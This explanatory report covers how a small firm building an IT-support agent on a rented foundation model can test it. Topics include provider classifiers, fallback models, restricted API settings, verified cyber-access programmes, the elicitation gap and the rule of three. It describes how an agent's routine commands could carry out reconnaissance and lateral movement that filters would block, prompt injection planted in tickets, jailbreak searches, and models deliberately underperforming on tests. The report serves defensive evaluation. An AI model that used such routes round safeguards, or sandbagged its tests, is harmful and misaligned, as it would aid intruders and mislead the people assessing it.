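# What Deployers Can Establish by Testing Foundation Models They Cannot Inspect

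## Who deployers are and what they need to know about a model

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many different products. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes it as a model that developers train on broad data and that other people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Familiar examples are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Few companies can afford to train one. Most companies that sell AI products instead rent one through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The product sends text to the model owner's computers and gets text back.

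A provider trains a model and sells access to it, while a deployer builds or runs a product on that model. Deployers range from individuals to multinationals, and their number grew fast from the start. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models went from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

A hypothetical firm of eight people, none of whom specialises in testing AI, sells an IT-support agent to other companies. When someone at a customer company files a ticket ("my laptop can't find the printer"), the firm's software sends the ticket and the firm's own instructions to a foundation model whose internals the firm has never seen. The model replies with a command. The software runs the command on the customer's machine, sends the result back to the model, and repeats the process until the problem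 disappears or a human takes over.

### What the law means by "deployer"

This firm is a deployer in the wide sense just given, but mostly not under EU law. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a "deployer" as whoever uses an AI system under their own authority in the course of work, which describes the firm's customers. The firm develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, so it is a provider of that system. It is also a "downstream provider" because the system integrates an AI model. If one of the eight looks up the duties of deployers under the Act, she will therefore find the rules for the firm's customers. Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amended *Article 3* keeps these definitions and adds one for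 small and medium-sized enterprises.

American statutes cut the word differently again. In California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, to "deploy" means to make a frontier model (one of the largest foundation models) available to a third party, so it is normally the model's own developer who deploys. In the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a deployer is a business using automated technology that materially influences decisions about things like jobs, lending, insurance or health care. A printer-fixing agent influences none of those. (The Colorado law replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains.)

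Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" to mean anyone who modifies another company's foundation model, either by training it further (fine-tuning) or by surrounding it with software that structures its work (scaffolding). The support firm is a downstream developer because its software turns a model that writes text into an agent that runs commands. Their analysis does not cover companies that use a model unmodified.

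### The underlying model, the served model and the product

People who talk about testing "the model" may mean any of three things. The underlying model is the trained model without the provider's filters. The served model, which answers API requests, is the underlying model plus the provider's filters, settings and fallbacks. The product is the served model plus the instructions, data, tools and controls that the deployer adds.

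A served model can differ greatly from the underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes two June 2026 releases of one underlying model. That model excels at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it can carry out other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and lateral movement (getting from one machine on a network to the next). A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies received it as Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards. Everyone else got Fable 5, which comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from answering. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete those high-risk requests.

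Anthropic then ran its cyber evaluations on Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block outright, and Fable 5 made no progress on any of them. Anyone who had tested only Fable 5 in that mode would have given a score of zero to a model whose unfiltered version, according to Anthropic, has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. Nobody tried to bypass the safeguards in these runs, so the results don't show what a persistent user could achieve. In November 2026, Anthropic again offered one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

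If the support firm builds its agent on Fable 5, a user who asks the agent to break into a server will probably trip a classifier. But the agent's routine work includes checking which machines an account can log in to and which version of the file-sharing service each one runs, then copying a script to another machine and running it as administrator. A technician does this to fix a broken network drive, but an intruder could use the same steps for reconnaissance and lateral movement. The firm has given these requests an innocent context, and it has given the agent passwords and the means to execute commands. The agent could therefore carry out steps that the provider's filter would have kept the model from explaining.

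Whether it does come back needs testing, because the filters might hold. Anthropic designed its cyber classifiers to cover offensive tasks beyond exploitation, and it retains 30 days of traffic partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. It also concedes that the classifiers sometimes catch harmless requests, so the firm might just as easily find that its agent keeps dropping to Opus 4.8 halfway through a repair.

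The claim that tools widen what a model can do is much less speculative. In Anthropic's own drug-design work, Mythos 5 used protein-design software without human help and matched or beat skilled human operators. It chose binding sites, ran the software and recovered from its own failures, producing strong candidates for nine of the 14 protein targets. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Davidson and others of inexpensive improvements to finished models, including tools, better prompts and scaffolding. Most of these raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have.

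Those figures come from much weaker models, and part of the effect may have shrunk. Fable 5 finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* from raw screenshots, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra helper tools. A stronger model needs less help, but it still can't restart someone's server without a login, which the support firm provides.

A deployer can also accidentally undermine a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened the safety training of models, including models available to customers only through an API.

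### Dangerous capabilities and the access to test for them

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as substantial help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It is usually judged by what the model adds, which Anthropic calls "uplift": help towards serious harm that a malicious person couldn't have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. SB 53, in AGORA's text, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. An agent that wipes one laptop by mistake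 falls far short of this definition, while an agent with administrator rights at a hundred companies is at least the kind of case the cyberattack clause is meant to cover.

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as a classifier or training the model to refuse. A jailbreak is a way to get around safeguards, often just by wording a request cleverly. Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Too little elicitation is dangerous because a tester can't tell from a low score whether the model is weak or was badly elicited.

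How much a tester can elicit from a model depends on access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) was written for the outside experts whom providers invite to examine a model before release. It sorts the kinds of access as follows.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the results are worth |
|---|---|---|
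| None before release | Query the model on sale, with its safeguards on | Safeguards can hide the true ceiling of ability; rate limits may leave too few samples |
| Black-box | Query the model before release; possibly read its raw reasoning, switch classifiers off, or use a version without harmlessness training | Can find dangerous abilities and jailbreaks, but depends heavily on the tester's elicitation |
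| Grey-box | Also see token probabilities, some internal activity and the classifiers' responses; fine-tune on the tester's own data | More accurate estimates and a more reliable upper bound |
| White-box | See and change the model's internal activity in full; fine-tune towards any objective; inspect the classifiers directly | The most accurate, including behaviour that input-output testing misses entirely |

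The support firm is in the top row. In everyday speech it has black-box access, since it sees only inputs and outputs, but the black-box row of Charnock and colleagues includes privileges that an ordinary customer doesn't get. They also bundle access, information and time into three levels. The lowest, AL1, combines black-box access with the ability to disable classifiers, a version of the model without harmlessness training, some non-public information and at least 20 business days. Even that, in their judgement, supports no more than basic assurance, because testers at AL1 will probably find only the obvious vulnerabilities. (Practice has often fallen short of it: outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.)

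The firm can inspect only its own product. At AL3, the highest level, a provider would show outside evaluators the architecture of its agent scaffolding. The firm wrote its own scaffolding, so it can read every instruction, list every tool and log every command. No outside evaluator of the underlying model will look at any of that.

### The firm's four questions

Before it sells the agent to another customer, the firm would like answers to four questions:

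1. What can the underlying model do?
2. What will the served model do for a determined user?
3. What does our product add?
4. Is the model still the one we tested?

The underlying model matters even to a firm that will use only the served one, because safeguards sometimes fail and expose the underlying model's abilities. Fable 5's result of zero does not show how bad such a failure would be.

A determined user rewords a request, retries it and splits it into pieces. For the support firm, that could be anyone who can file a ticket. Anthropic reports that participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's classifiers and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for all kinds of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute nevertheless made progress towards one in a brief first session, and Anthropic thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible.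 Eight people testing for an afternoon are unlikely to improve on the bounty hunters' search, but they can try attacks that make sense against a help desk, which the bounty hunters had no particular reason to attempt.

What the product adds is mostly reach: commands, passwords, customers' files. Here the firm knows more than the provider does.

The service a deployer tested may also change afterward. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would keep refining the classifiers, so a deployer's results could become outdated even if the underlying model stayed the same. Anthropic later suspended all access to Fable 5 for a time, then restored it. By November, it was already replacing version 5.1 with 5.2.

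### Who should do the testing

One side of the dispute holds that deployers must test because they know the use best. Williams and colleagues argue that providers lack the capacity and sector knowledge to adapt their models to every trade, and are unlikely to foresee the risks of every modification. Anthropic doesn't know which administrator accounts the support agent holds, so if the firm doesn't test this model with those accounts, nobody will. Williams and colleagues list testing the modified model for new dangerous capabilities among the duties that policymakers could place on downstream developers. A direct duty would also let a regulator deal with the company that made a risky change instead of waiting for the provider to act.

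The other side holds that deployers can't test what matters and that nobody should ask them to certify it. Charnock and colleagues say that even professional evaluators cannot reliably evaluate a commercial model if that is all they have access to. Williams and colleagues, who present both cases, grant that a company with only API access may struggle to identify or reduce risks, and that regulation tends to burden small companies most. They also worry about the quality of safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its setting). If thousands of firms had to produce them, there might not be enough qualified people to write them or enough regulators to read them. An opponent of deployer testing could add that if the support firm certified that its model has no dangerous cyber abilities, the certificate might rest on evidence no better than Fable 5's zero.

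However, Williams and colleagues sketch a lighter duty, under which a deployer would show that its modified model stays within the bounds of the provider's safety case, without having to certify the underlying model. The provider would then have to share enough of that case for an outsider to find the bounds, which they note might require a separate rule. They recommend regulating providers first, and regulating deployers only where deployers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

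Lawmakers have so far put the burden of evaluation on the companies that train the models. According to AGORA, SB 53 requires assessments of catastrophic risk only from frontier model developers with revenues above $500 million, and its preamble mentions sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. The EU requires evaluations from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that the EU's AI Office expected very few companies that modify such models to come under the rules for model providers. Neither duty applies to a firm of eight people that rents its model. Whether the firm should test anyway depends a good deal on how much of the danger in its agent comes from the model and how much from the agent's passwords, and on whether the firm can assess the danger from the passwords without knowing the danger from the model.

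## What a customer's API access shows, hides and permits

Suppose the support firm builds its agent on Claude Fable 5.2, and one of its eight employees wants to know how much the agent would help an intruder. She sets up a few virtual machines as a practice network and writes 40 tasks for it, such as finding the machine that holds the payroll files and copying them off it. A script sends each task to the API and grades the outcome. Each request passes through several of Anthropic's systems, any of which can determine the outcome regardless of what the model could have done.

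### One request from end to end

The API checks the form of each request before running the model. If the request includes a setting that the model doesn't support, the API returns a 400 error instead, which testers are unlikely to mistake for a test result.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that safety classifiers can decline a request before the model has written anything, or stop the model partway through its answer. In both cases the script receives a response with the HTTP code 200, which means success. The refusal appears only in the fields inside the response, which give a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category. The categories are "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with building competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (asking the model to print its internal reasoning) and "general_harms" for everything else. The model itself can also refuse. Anthropic gives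 these refusals the same stop reason as a classifier's block, so a tester has to check the category to tell them apart.

If no classifier intervenes, the model reasons and then answers or calls a tool. The API returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the script can't read but has to store and send back with the next request. A task that takes the agent 30 steps involves 30 requests, and a classifier can end the task at any of them.

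Finally, a different model may take over after a refusal. This happens automatically in Anthropic's own apps, but API customers must opt in. They can then let the API pick the fallback model that Anthropic recommends for the category, or name up to three models themselves. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists two permitted fallback models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The fallback model's answer looks like any other, except that its "model" field names the fallback model and its usage record lists both attempts.

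### Scores that belong to the filter or the fallback model

In a hypothetical test of 40 tasks, classifiers stop 18, and Fable 5.2 solves 15 of the other 22. With fallback on, Opus 4.8 takes over the 18 stopped tasks and solves six. The score is 15 out of 22 if stopped tasks are excluded, 15 out of 40 if they count as failures, and 21 out of 40 with fallback on.

| What the tester counts | Score | What the score describes |
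|---|---|---|
| Solved tasks out of all 40, fallback off | 15 of 40 (38%) | Fable 5.2 together with its classifiers |
| Solved tasks out of those that no classifier stopped | 15 of 22 (68%) | Fable 5.2 on the tasks that got through |
| Solved tasks out of all 40, fallback on | 21 of 40 (53%) | Fable 5.2, its classifiers and Opus 4.8 together |

None of the three scores measures Fable 5.2's own ability on the 40 tasks. The 22 tasks behind the 68%, the score that looks closest, aren't a fair sample because the classifiers that let them through look for offensive work. The other two scores are valid measures of what the served model does for a user who asks once and doesn't try again. Which of the two applies depends on whether the product runs with fallback on.

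Refusals are easy to mistake for genuine failures because common tools score them the same way by default. According to *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the institute's evaluation tool Inspect treats a refusal like any other model output. The agent usually stops, and the task goes to scoring and typically receives a zero, as a genuine failure would. A tester can set Inspect to raise an error on refusal instead, but then needs a second setting to keep the first refusal from stopping the whole test run. When a fallback model takes over, Inspect records which model served each request and logs the number of fallbacks for each task.

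Several details of the fallback system can still muddle a score:

- After a conversation falls back, the API remembers this for about an hour and may send later turns straight to the fallback model. Those turns carry no marker of a handover, because no model declined them. Anthropic identifies conversations by a fingerprint of their opening content, so a tester who reruns an identical task within the hour may never reach Fable 5.2 at all.
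- If a classifier interrupts an answer that the API is streaming (sending piece by piece), the fallback model carries on from the partial text. Without streaming, it starts afresh. The same task can therefore yield a joint effort or the work of Opus 4.8 alone.
- The fallback model doesn't receive Fable 5.2's reasoning, so it takes over a half-finished task without the thinking behind it.
- If the fallback model has hit its rate limit, the customer gets the refusal after all. A test on a busy afternoon could score lower than the same test at night.

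Some of the 18 stops may also be false alarms. Anthropic bills for refusals that arrive before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, and "cyber" is not one of them. That suggests the cyber classifier stops harmless work more often than the biology classifier does, which matters to a firm whose product logs in to machines all day. The firm's ordinary monitoring could miss these stops. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a system that only counts errors won't detect refusals, because the API returns them as successful responses.

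Results can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more, and over a broader range of dual-use topics, when a user is flagged as high-risk. A tester who sends 40 intrusion tasks in a row seems likely to be flagged. If she is, her later results will show the model being more cautious than it is with ordinary customers.

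The firm should therefore record, for every request, which model it asked for, which model answered, the stop reason, the category and the usage record. This takes almost no effort, and without it nobody can tell afterwards which row of the table a score belongs to.

### What customers can no longer set or see

Testers once had more control over the model itself. The table lists what a customer meets on Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's migration guide.

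| What a tester may want to do | What happens on Fable 5.2 | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's reasoning | Anthropic encrypts it; a summary is available | Evidence on whether the model failed or chose not to act |
| Switch reasoning off | Error | A comparison with and without reasoning |
| Force the model to call a tool | Error | A way to separate skill with a tool from willingness to use it |
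| Write the first words of the model's answer ("prefilling") | Error | Control over the form and starting point of an answer |
| Set temperature, top-p or top-k, which govern how randomly the model picks its words | Customers must leave them out; some values cause an error | Control over how much the answers vary |
| Change earlier context but keep the reasoning that followed | Error, unless the customer lets the API drop that reasoning | A rerun with a single detail changed |

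Claude Opus 5 restricted prefilling and the sampling settings but still let customers turn reasoning off at most effort levels and force a tool call. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the removal of both options among that model's breaking changes. The remaining control is an "effort" setting for how deeply the model reasons. Its defaults can distort a comparison, because a request that omits the setting runs at medium effort on Opus 5.5 and at high effort on Fable 5.2.

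For a small deployer, the restriction in the last row of the table is probably the most serious. Suppose the agent reads a ticket containing a malicious instruction and then copies a file it should have left alone. The most direct way to test whether the instruction caused this would be to delete it from the ticket and let the agent continue from the same point. But each block of reasoning is now valid only with the exact instructions, tools and messages that came before it. The tester can have the API drop the reasoning, but then she has changed two things at once. Her best remaining option is to run the whole conversation from the start many times, with and without the instruction, and compare how often the agent copies the file. This works, but it takes more runs and shows how often such an instruction has an effect rather than whether it had one on this occasion.

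According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the rule applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2, but on Opus 5.5 it applies only to API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. A published test that edits earlier turns may therefore run on Opus 5.5 for a university with an older account but fail for a firm with a newer one. Fable 5.2's reasoning blocks also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so if another company sends the firm a transcript of an incident, the firm can replay the visible conversation but not the reasoning.

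### OpenAI, Google and a model the firm runs itself

Switching to another provider wouldn't recover much. OpenAI's API also hides the model's reasoning, though customers can see how many tokens (word fragments) the model spent on it and can pass the reasoning in encrypted form from one request to the next. Customers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, and so they lose other controls too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to delete temperature, top-p and token probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. Token probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each possible token. Charnock and colleagues use them to distinguish grey-box from black-box access, so ordinary customers don't have grey-box access to Astra. Smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna can still run without reasoning, which gives testers somewhat more access, but to a weaker model.

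Google sets similar limits. Google's *Thinking* lists low, medium and high reasoning for Gemini 4 Argon, with no setting for off. Google also warns that the model may answer some requests without reasoning whatever the setting, so a tester can't turn reasoning off or be sure that it is on. Customers can get summaries of the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* advises leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0, because lower values can make the model loop or reason worse. In a blog post on Google's migration guide, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept the old settings, including temperature, but ignore them. This is worse for a tester than an error message, because she may set the temperature to zero to make her runs vary less and then report a degree of control that she never had.

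The model name in a request does not alone guarantee which model will answer. In October 2026, Google began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A downloadable model is quite different. A firm that runs Google's Gemma 4 on its own machines holds the weights and the software around them, so it can read the reasoning, record token probabilities, set the temperature, start the model's answer for it and edit any earlier turn. Nobody can swap the model overnight. When letanloc, in *Disable thinking for Gemma 4*, asked on Google's developer forum how to turn reasoning off, one reply pointed to a single marker in the system prompt or a single line of configuration. (Another user, who had the same trouble through a hosted API, wasn't sure that the advice worked there.)

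But the firm can infer little from Gemma 4's results about how Fable 5.2 would do on the same tasks. If the firm moved its product to the downloadable model so that it could test the model properly, it would also lose the provider's classifiers and have to supply its own filters. The downloadable model is still useful even if the product never runs on it, because the employee can use it to debug her 40 tasks and check whether they are solvable and whether the scoring works before she runs them through any provider's filter.

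### Why providers impose these limits

Anthropic's main reason for protecting the reasoning is to prevent "distillation", which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's terms forbid this without permission. According to Anthropic, it still happens on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts, and a common technique is to alter the earlier turns of a conversation. The company began with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. Binding reasoning to one account also makes it harder for a banned user to continue from a new account, and keeps a leaked transcript from exposing private information.

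This restriction is partly commercial self-protection, but it also has a safety rationale. A copied model can inherit the original's abilities without its safeguards, and the classifiers described above would not cover the copy. Developers can still add instructions or change tools in mid-conversation as long as they leave the history intact. That is workable for a support agent, but the restriction limits testers more, because much of their work involves altering the history and observing what changes.

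The case for the cyber filters is stronger still. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. The company says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, with no person guiding each step. If that is right, a provider can hardly offer the unfiltered model to anyone who says they are running a test, because the support firm's 40 tasks would look the same coming from an attacker.

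Some restrictions have no security rationale. Google's advice on temperature is about performance, and providers may have removed some of the other settings because they fit badly with models that reason before they answer.

### What happens to a customer who tests for cyber ability

Running the employee's 40 tasks could interrupt the firm's access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI runs extra automated checks for suspicious activity in customers' traffic to API models that it rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity. If that activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the models concerned, and requests then fail with the error code "cyber_policy". OpenAI says that it is still calibrating the system and that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

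A customer can attach a "safety identifier", a code unique to each end user, to its requests. OpenAI may then suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review, rather than the entire organisation, which it may suspend if there are no identifiers. Customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store their traffic, face an additional check that can block single requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer.

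If the support firm runs its tests from the same OpenAI organisation as its product and sends no identifiers, an afternoon of testing by one employee could shut down the help desk for every customer. OpenAI mentions a seven-day period, and anyone who needs access back sooner has to contact support. The firm should send identifiers even if it never runs tests, because users who file tickets could exceed the same thresholds. It should also give the tester her own identifier and keep test results separate from production, because her results may change after a warning.

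### Verified access for defenders

Both companies offer a way to get fewer refusals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives qualifying security professionals models with less restrictive classifiers, in three tiers called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense. An organisation must describe its security work, prove its identity and attest to security controls, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Anthropic also considers where the organisation operates and whom it ultimately serves, and is more cautious about those that mainly supply military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

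OpenAI's programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and triaging vulnerabilities. It reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and developing exploits. It also reduces refusals on Astra and gives access to specialised cyber models, the strongest of which needs further approval. Red is for organisations, but individuals can apply for Blue if they have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Google's documentation lists a "Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive" model alongside the ordinary one, which suggests a similar split.

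The support firm might not be admitted to Anthropic's programme. Anthropic built it for defence and warns that organisations whose main business lies elsewhere may not be eligible, and the firm's main business is fixing printers. The firm would also have to tighten its security. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires even members of the lowest tier to use phishing-resistant login methods and to stop using API keys, the long passwords most small companies use to connect to a model.

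If Anthropic approved the firm, the approval would cover security work on the firm's own code, products and infrastructure, which seems to include attacking its own agent in its own practice network. She could then also run the 40 tasks on Claude Mythos 5.2, the counterpart of Fable 5.2 that only verified organisations can use. The results would be the best evidence she could get of what the underlying model can do.

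Her customers, however, get Fable 5.2 with its ordinary classifiers, and a test with reduced classifiers can't show how well the ordinary ones work. The firm also may not remove this difference by putting the verified model into its product. Anthropic is taking applications for managed services, in which a company's own staff run the model and the customer receives only finished work such as a report, but it isn't yet reviewing applications for products that customers use themselves. The support agent takes instructions from anyone with a ticket and would count as an "unconstrained product", so the firm can only register its interest for now. OpenAI likewise bars Daybreak from customer-facing applications and downstream product traffic, and refers companies with such plans to a separate partner programme.

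Approval shows that a provider trusts the firm with a stronger tool for internal work. It is not an assessment of the firm's product, so a sales page that cited it as evidence that the agent is safe would mislead customers.

Verified access can also lead testers to compare models at different settings without realizing it. Before GPT-6.1 Terra, an approved OpenAI project that didn't specify a Daybreak level got the highest one available to it. Starting with that model, a project that doesn't specify a level gets the standard refusals. An approved tester who leaves the setting out may therefore compare the permissive version of an older model with the ordinary version of a newer one, and conclude that the newer model is much less capable or much better behaved. She can avoid this by setting the level explicitly each time.

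### Terms of service and the safe-harbour proposal

Anthropic's Usage Policy still applies to verified customers, even though approval relaxes the filters for them. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy forbids using the company's services to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. It also covers dual-use work done maliciously, without proper authorisation or beyond what the authorisation covers. Under that wording, a test on the firm's own practice network seems acceptable, but the same test on a customer's live network would need the customer's explicit permission. The automated checks respond to traffic, so a tester who has broken no rule can still lose access temporarily.

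*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that providers' terms, and the account suspensions that enforced them, deterred good-faith testing of models. It asked the leading AI companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect it from account suspensions. The idea came from computer security, where many companies promise not to pursue researchers who look for flaws and report them responsibly.

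Providers have since built narrower arrangements. Under a safe harbour, a tester acts first and the provider then judges her conduct, whereas under the Cyber Verification Program and Daybreak, the provider decides beforehand who may do what, and on which models. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw its permission. OpenAI's warnings, human review and appeals lessen the impact of a suspension, but neither its cybersecurity rules nor Anthropic's programme guarantees that an unapproved tester who acts in good faith will keep her account.

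Providers have a fair point, since they can't tell from traffic whether a user is acting in good faith, and an attacker could claim to be. The vetted programmes also give real defenders models with fewer safeguards, which is more than the 2024 proposal asked for. But they do little for a company outside the security business that only wants to know whether its own product is dangerous.

Such a company can still do a fair amount without anyone's approval. Anthropic's generally available models will review code, model threats and look for vulnerabilities in a customer's own source code, so the firm can have Fable 5.2 check the software around its agent. The employee can also rewrite many of her 40 tasks so that they need no exploit. For example, whether someone in sales can get the payroll files by asking in a ticket depends on the agent's credentials, and she can test that with a dummy file.

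## What a clean test result proves

The support firm's tester puts a dummy payroll file on a server in her practice network. Posing as someone in sales, she files 300 tickets that ask for the file under various pretexts, and the agent never copies it. She would like to tell customers that the agent can't leak payroll files, or at least that it almost never will. Her 300 clean tickets support the second claim, which is about frequency, much more strongly than the first, which is about ability.

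### Tests give lower bounds on ability

If the agent had copied the file once and the tester had confirmed that it arrived, she would have known that one person with one method can get it. Her 300 unsuccessful tickets show only that she didn't get it with the wording, tools and time she used. A test result is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that more thorough testing can't supply an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has found the most a model can do.

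The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test brought out and what better elicitation would have brought out, and it can be large. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory bug) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With different scaffolding from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a smaller gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33% on a set of software-repair tasks with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

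With newer models, a good deal of the gap between what a test shows and what the model can do comes from how long the tester lets the model work. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably finish cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, and with 50 million tokens, tasks that take about 14 hours. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens. In an earlier experiment, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded these as tasks the model couldn't do.

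A tester can look for this problem by plotting successes against tokens spent. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score understates what the model can do. A flat curve can mean that extra tokens would not help, as on a medical benchmark where every model AISI tested levelled off within the usual budget. But a curve can also flatten because the test limits the number of steps or allows only one answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual budgets and up to 999 submissions per run. They still present their results as a lower bound because they used only simple, general methods.

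Whether a limit spoils the firm's test depends on what the tester wants to know. If the support agent always hands over to a human after 30 steps, a test that stops at step 30 is a fair test of the product, but not of the underlying model, which an intruder could run for much longer elsewhere.

### When an unsuccessful attack is good evidence

The lower-bound argument is correct, but an unsuccessful attack can still be useful evidence. Barnett and Thiergart grant that, for misuse, a tester doesn't have to find everything a model could do, only what an attacker could find. Someone who knows the product well may be able to find whatever a bored employee in sales could, but probably not everything a professional criminal could.

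How much an unsuccessful attack proves also depends on how often the same attack works on a flawed agent. Kaur (2026) gives a numerical example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a tester's campaign succeeds against 90% of flawed agents and 10% of acceptable ones, an unsuccessful campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable agent as with a flawed one. A tester would need about 4,400 clean answers to get equally strong evidence from a fixed list of prompts, if a risky model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one fails half as often. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable agents, an unsuccessful one is only one and a half times as likely with an acceptable agent as with a flawed one, and the tester learns very little from it.

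The firm can estimate these rates with little effort. A colleague makes one copy of the agent with a deliberate hole, such as permission to read every folder, and another that can't reach the payroll server. The tester attacks both without knowing which is which. If she can't get the file out of the copy with the hole, her clean result on the real agent is almost no evidence that the file is safe. Kaur warns that a campaign in which each ticket builds on the last answer counts as one trial, even if it runs to 100 tickets.

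This calibration assumes that a real hole resembles the planted one and that the model isn't deliberately underperforming. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests give no upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

### The rule of three

The claim about how often the agent fails is easier to make precise. The agent fails a ticket when it copies the file for someone with no right to it. Let *p* be the share of tickets it fails. The chance that one ticket comes back clean is then 1 − *p*, and if the tickets are independent, the chance that all *n* do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

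A clean run is still possible when *p* is fairly high, just unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest *p* left standing satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. They considered it accurate when a report covered more than 30 patients.

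| Clean, independent tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 conversations | Chance of a clean run if the agent fails once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 7,500 | 96% |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | practically none |

So the tester's 300 clean tickets are compatible with 1,000 leaked payroll files in 100,000 conversations of the same kind. She would need about 30,000 clean tickets to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

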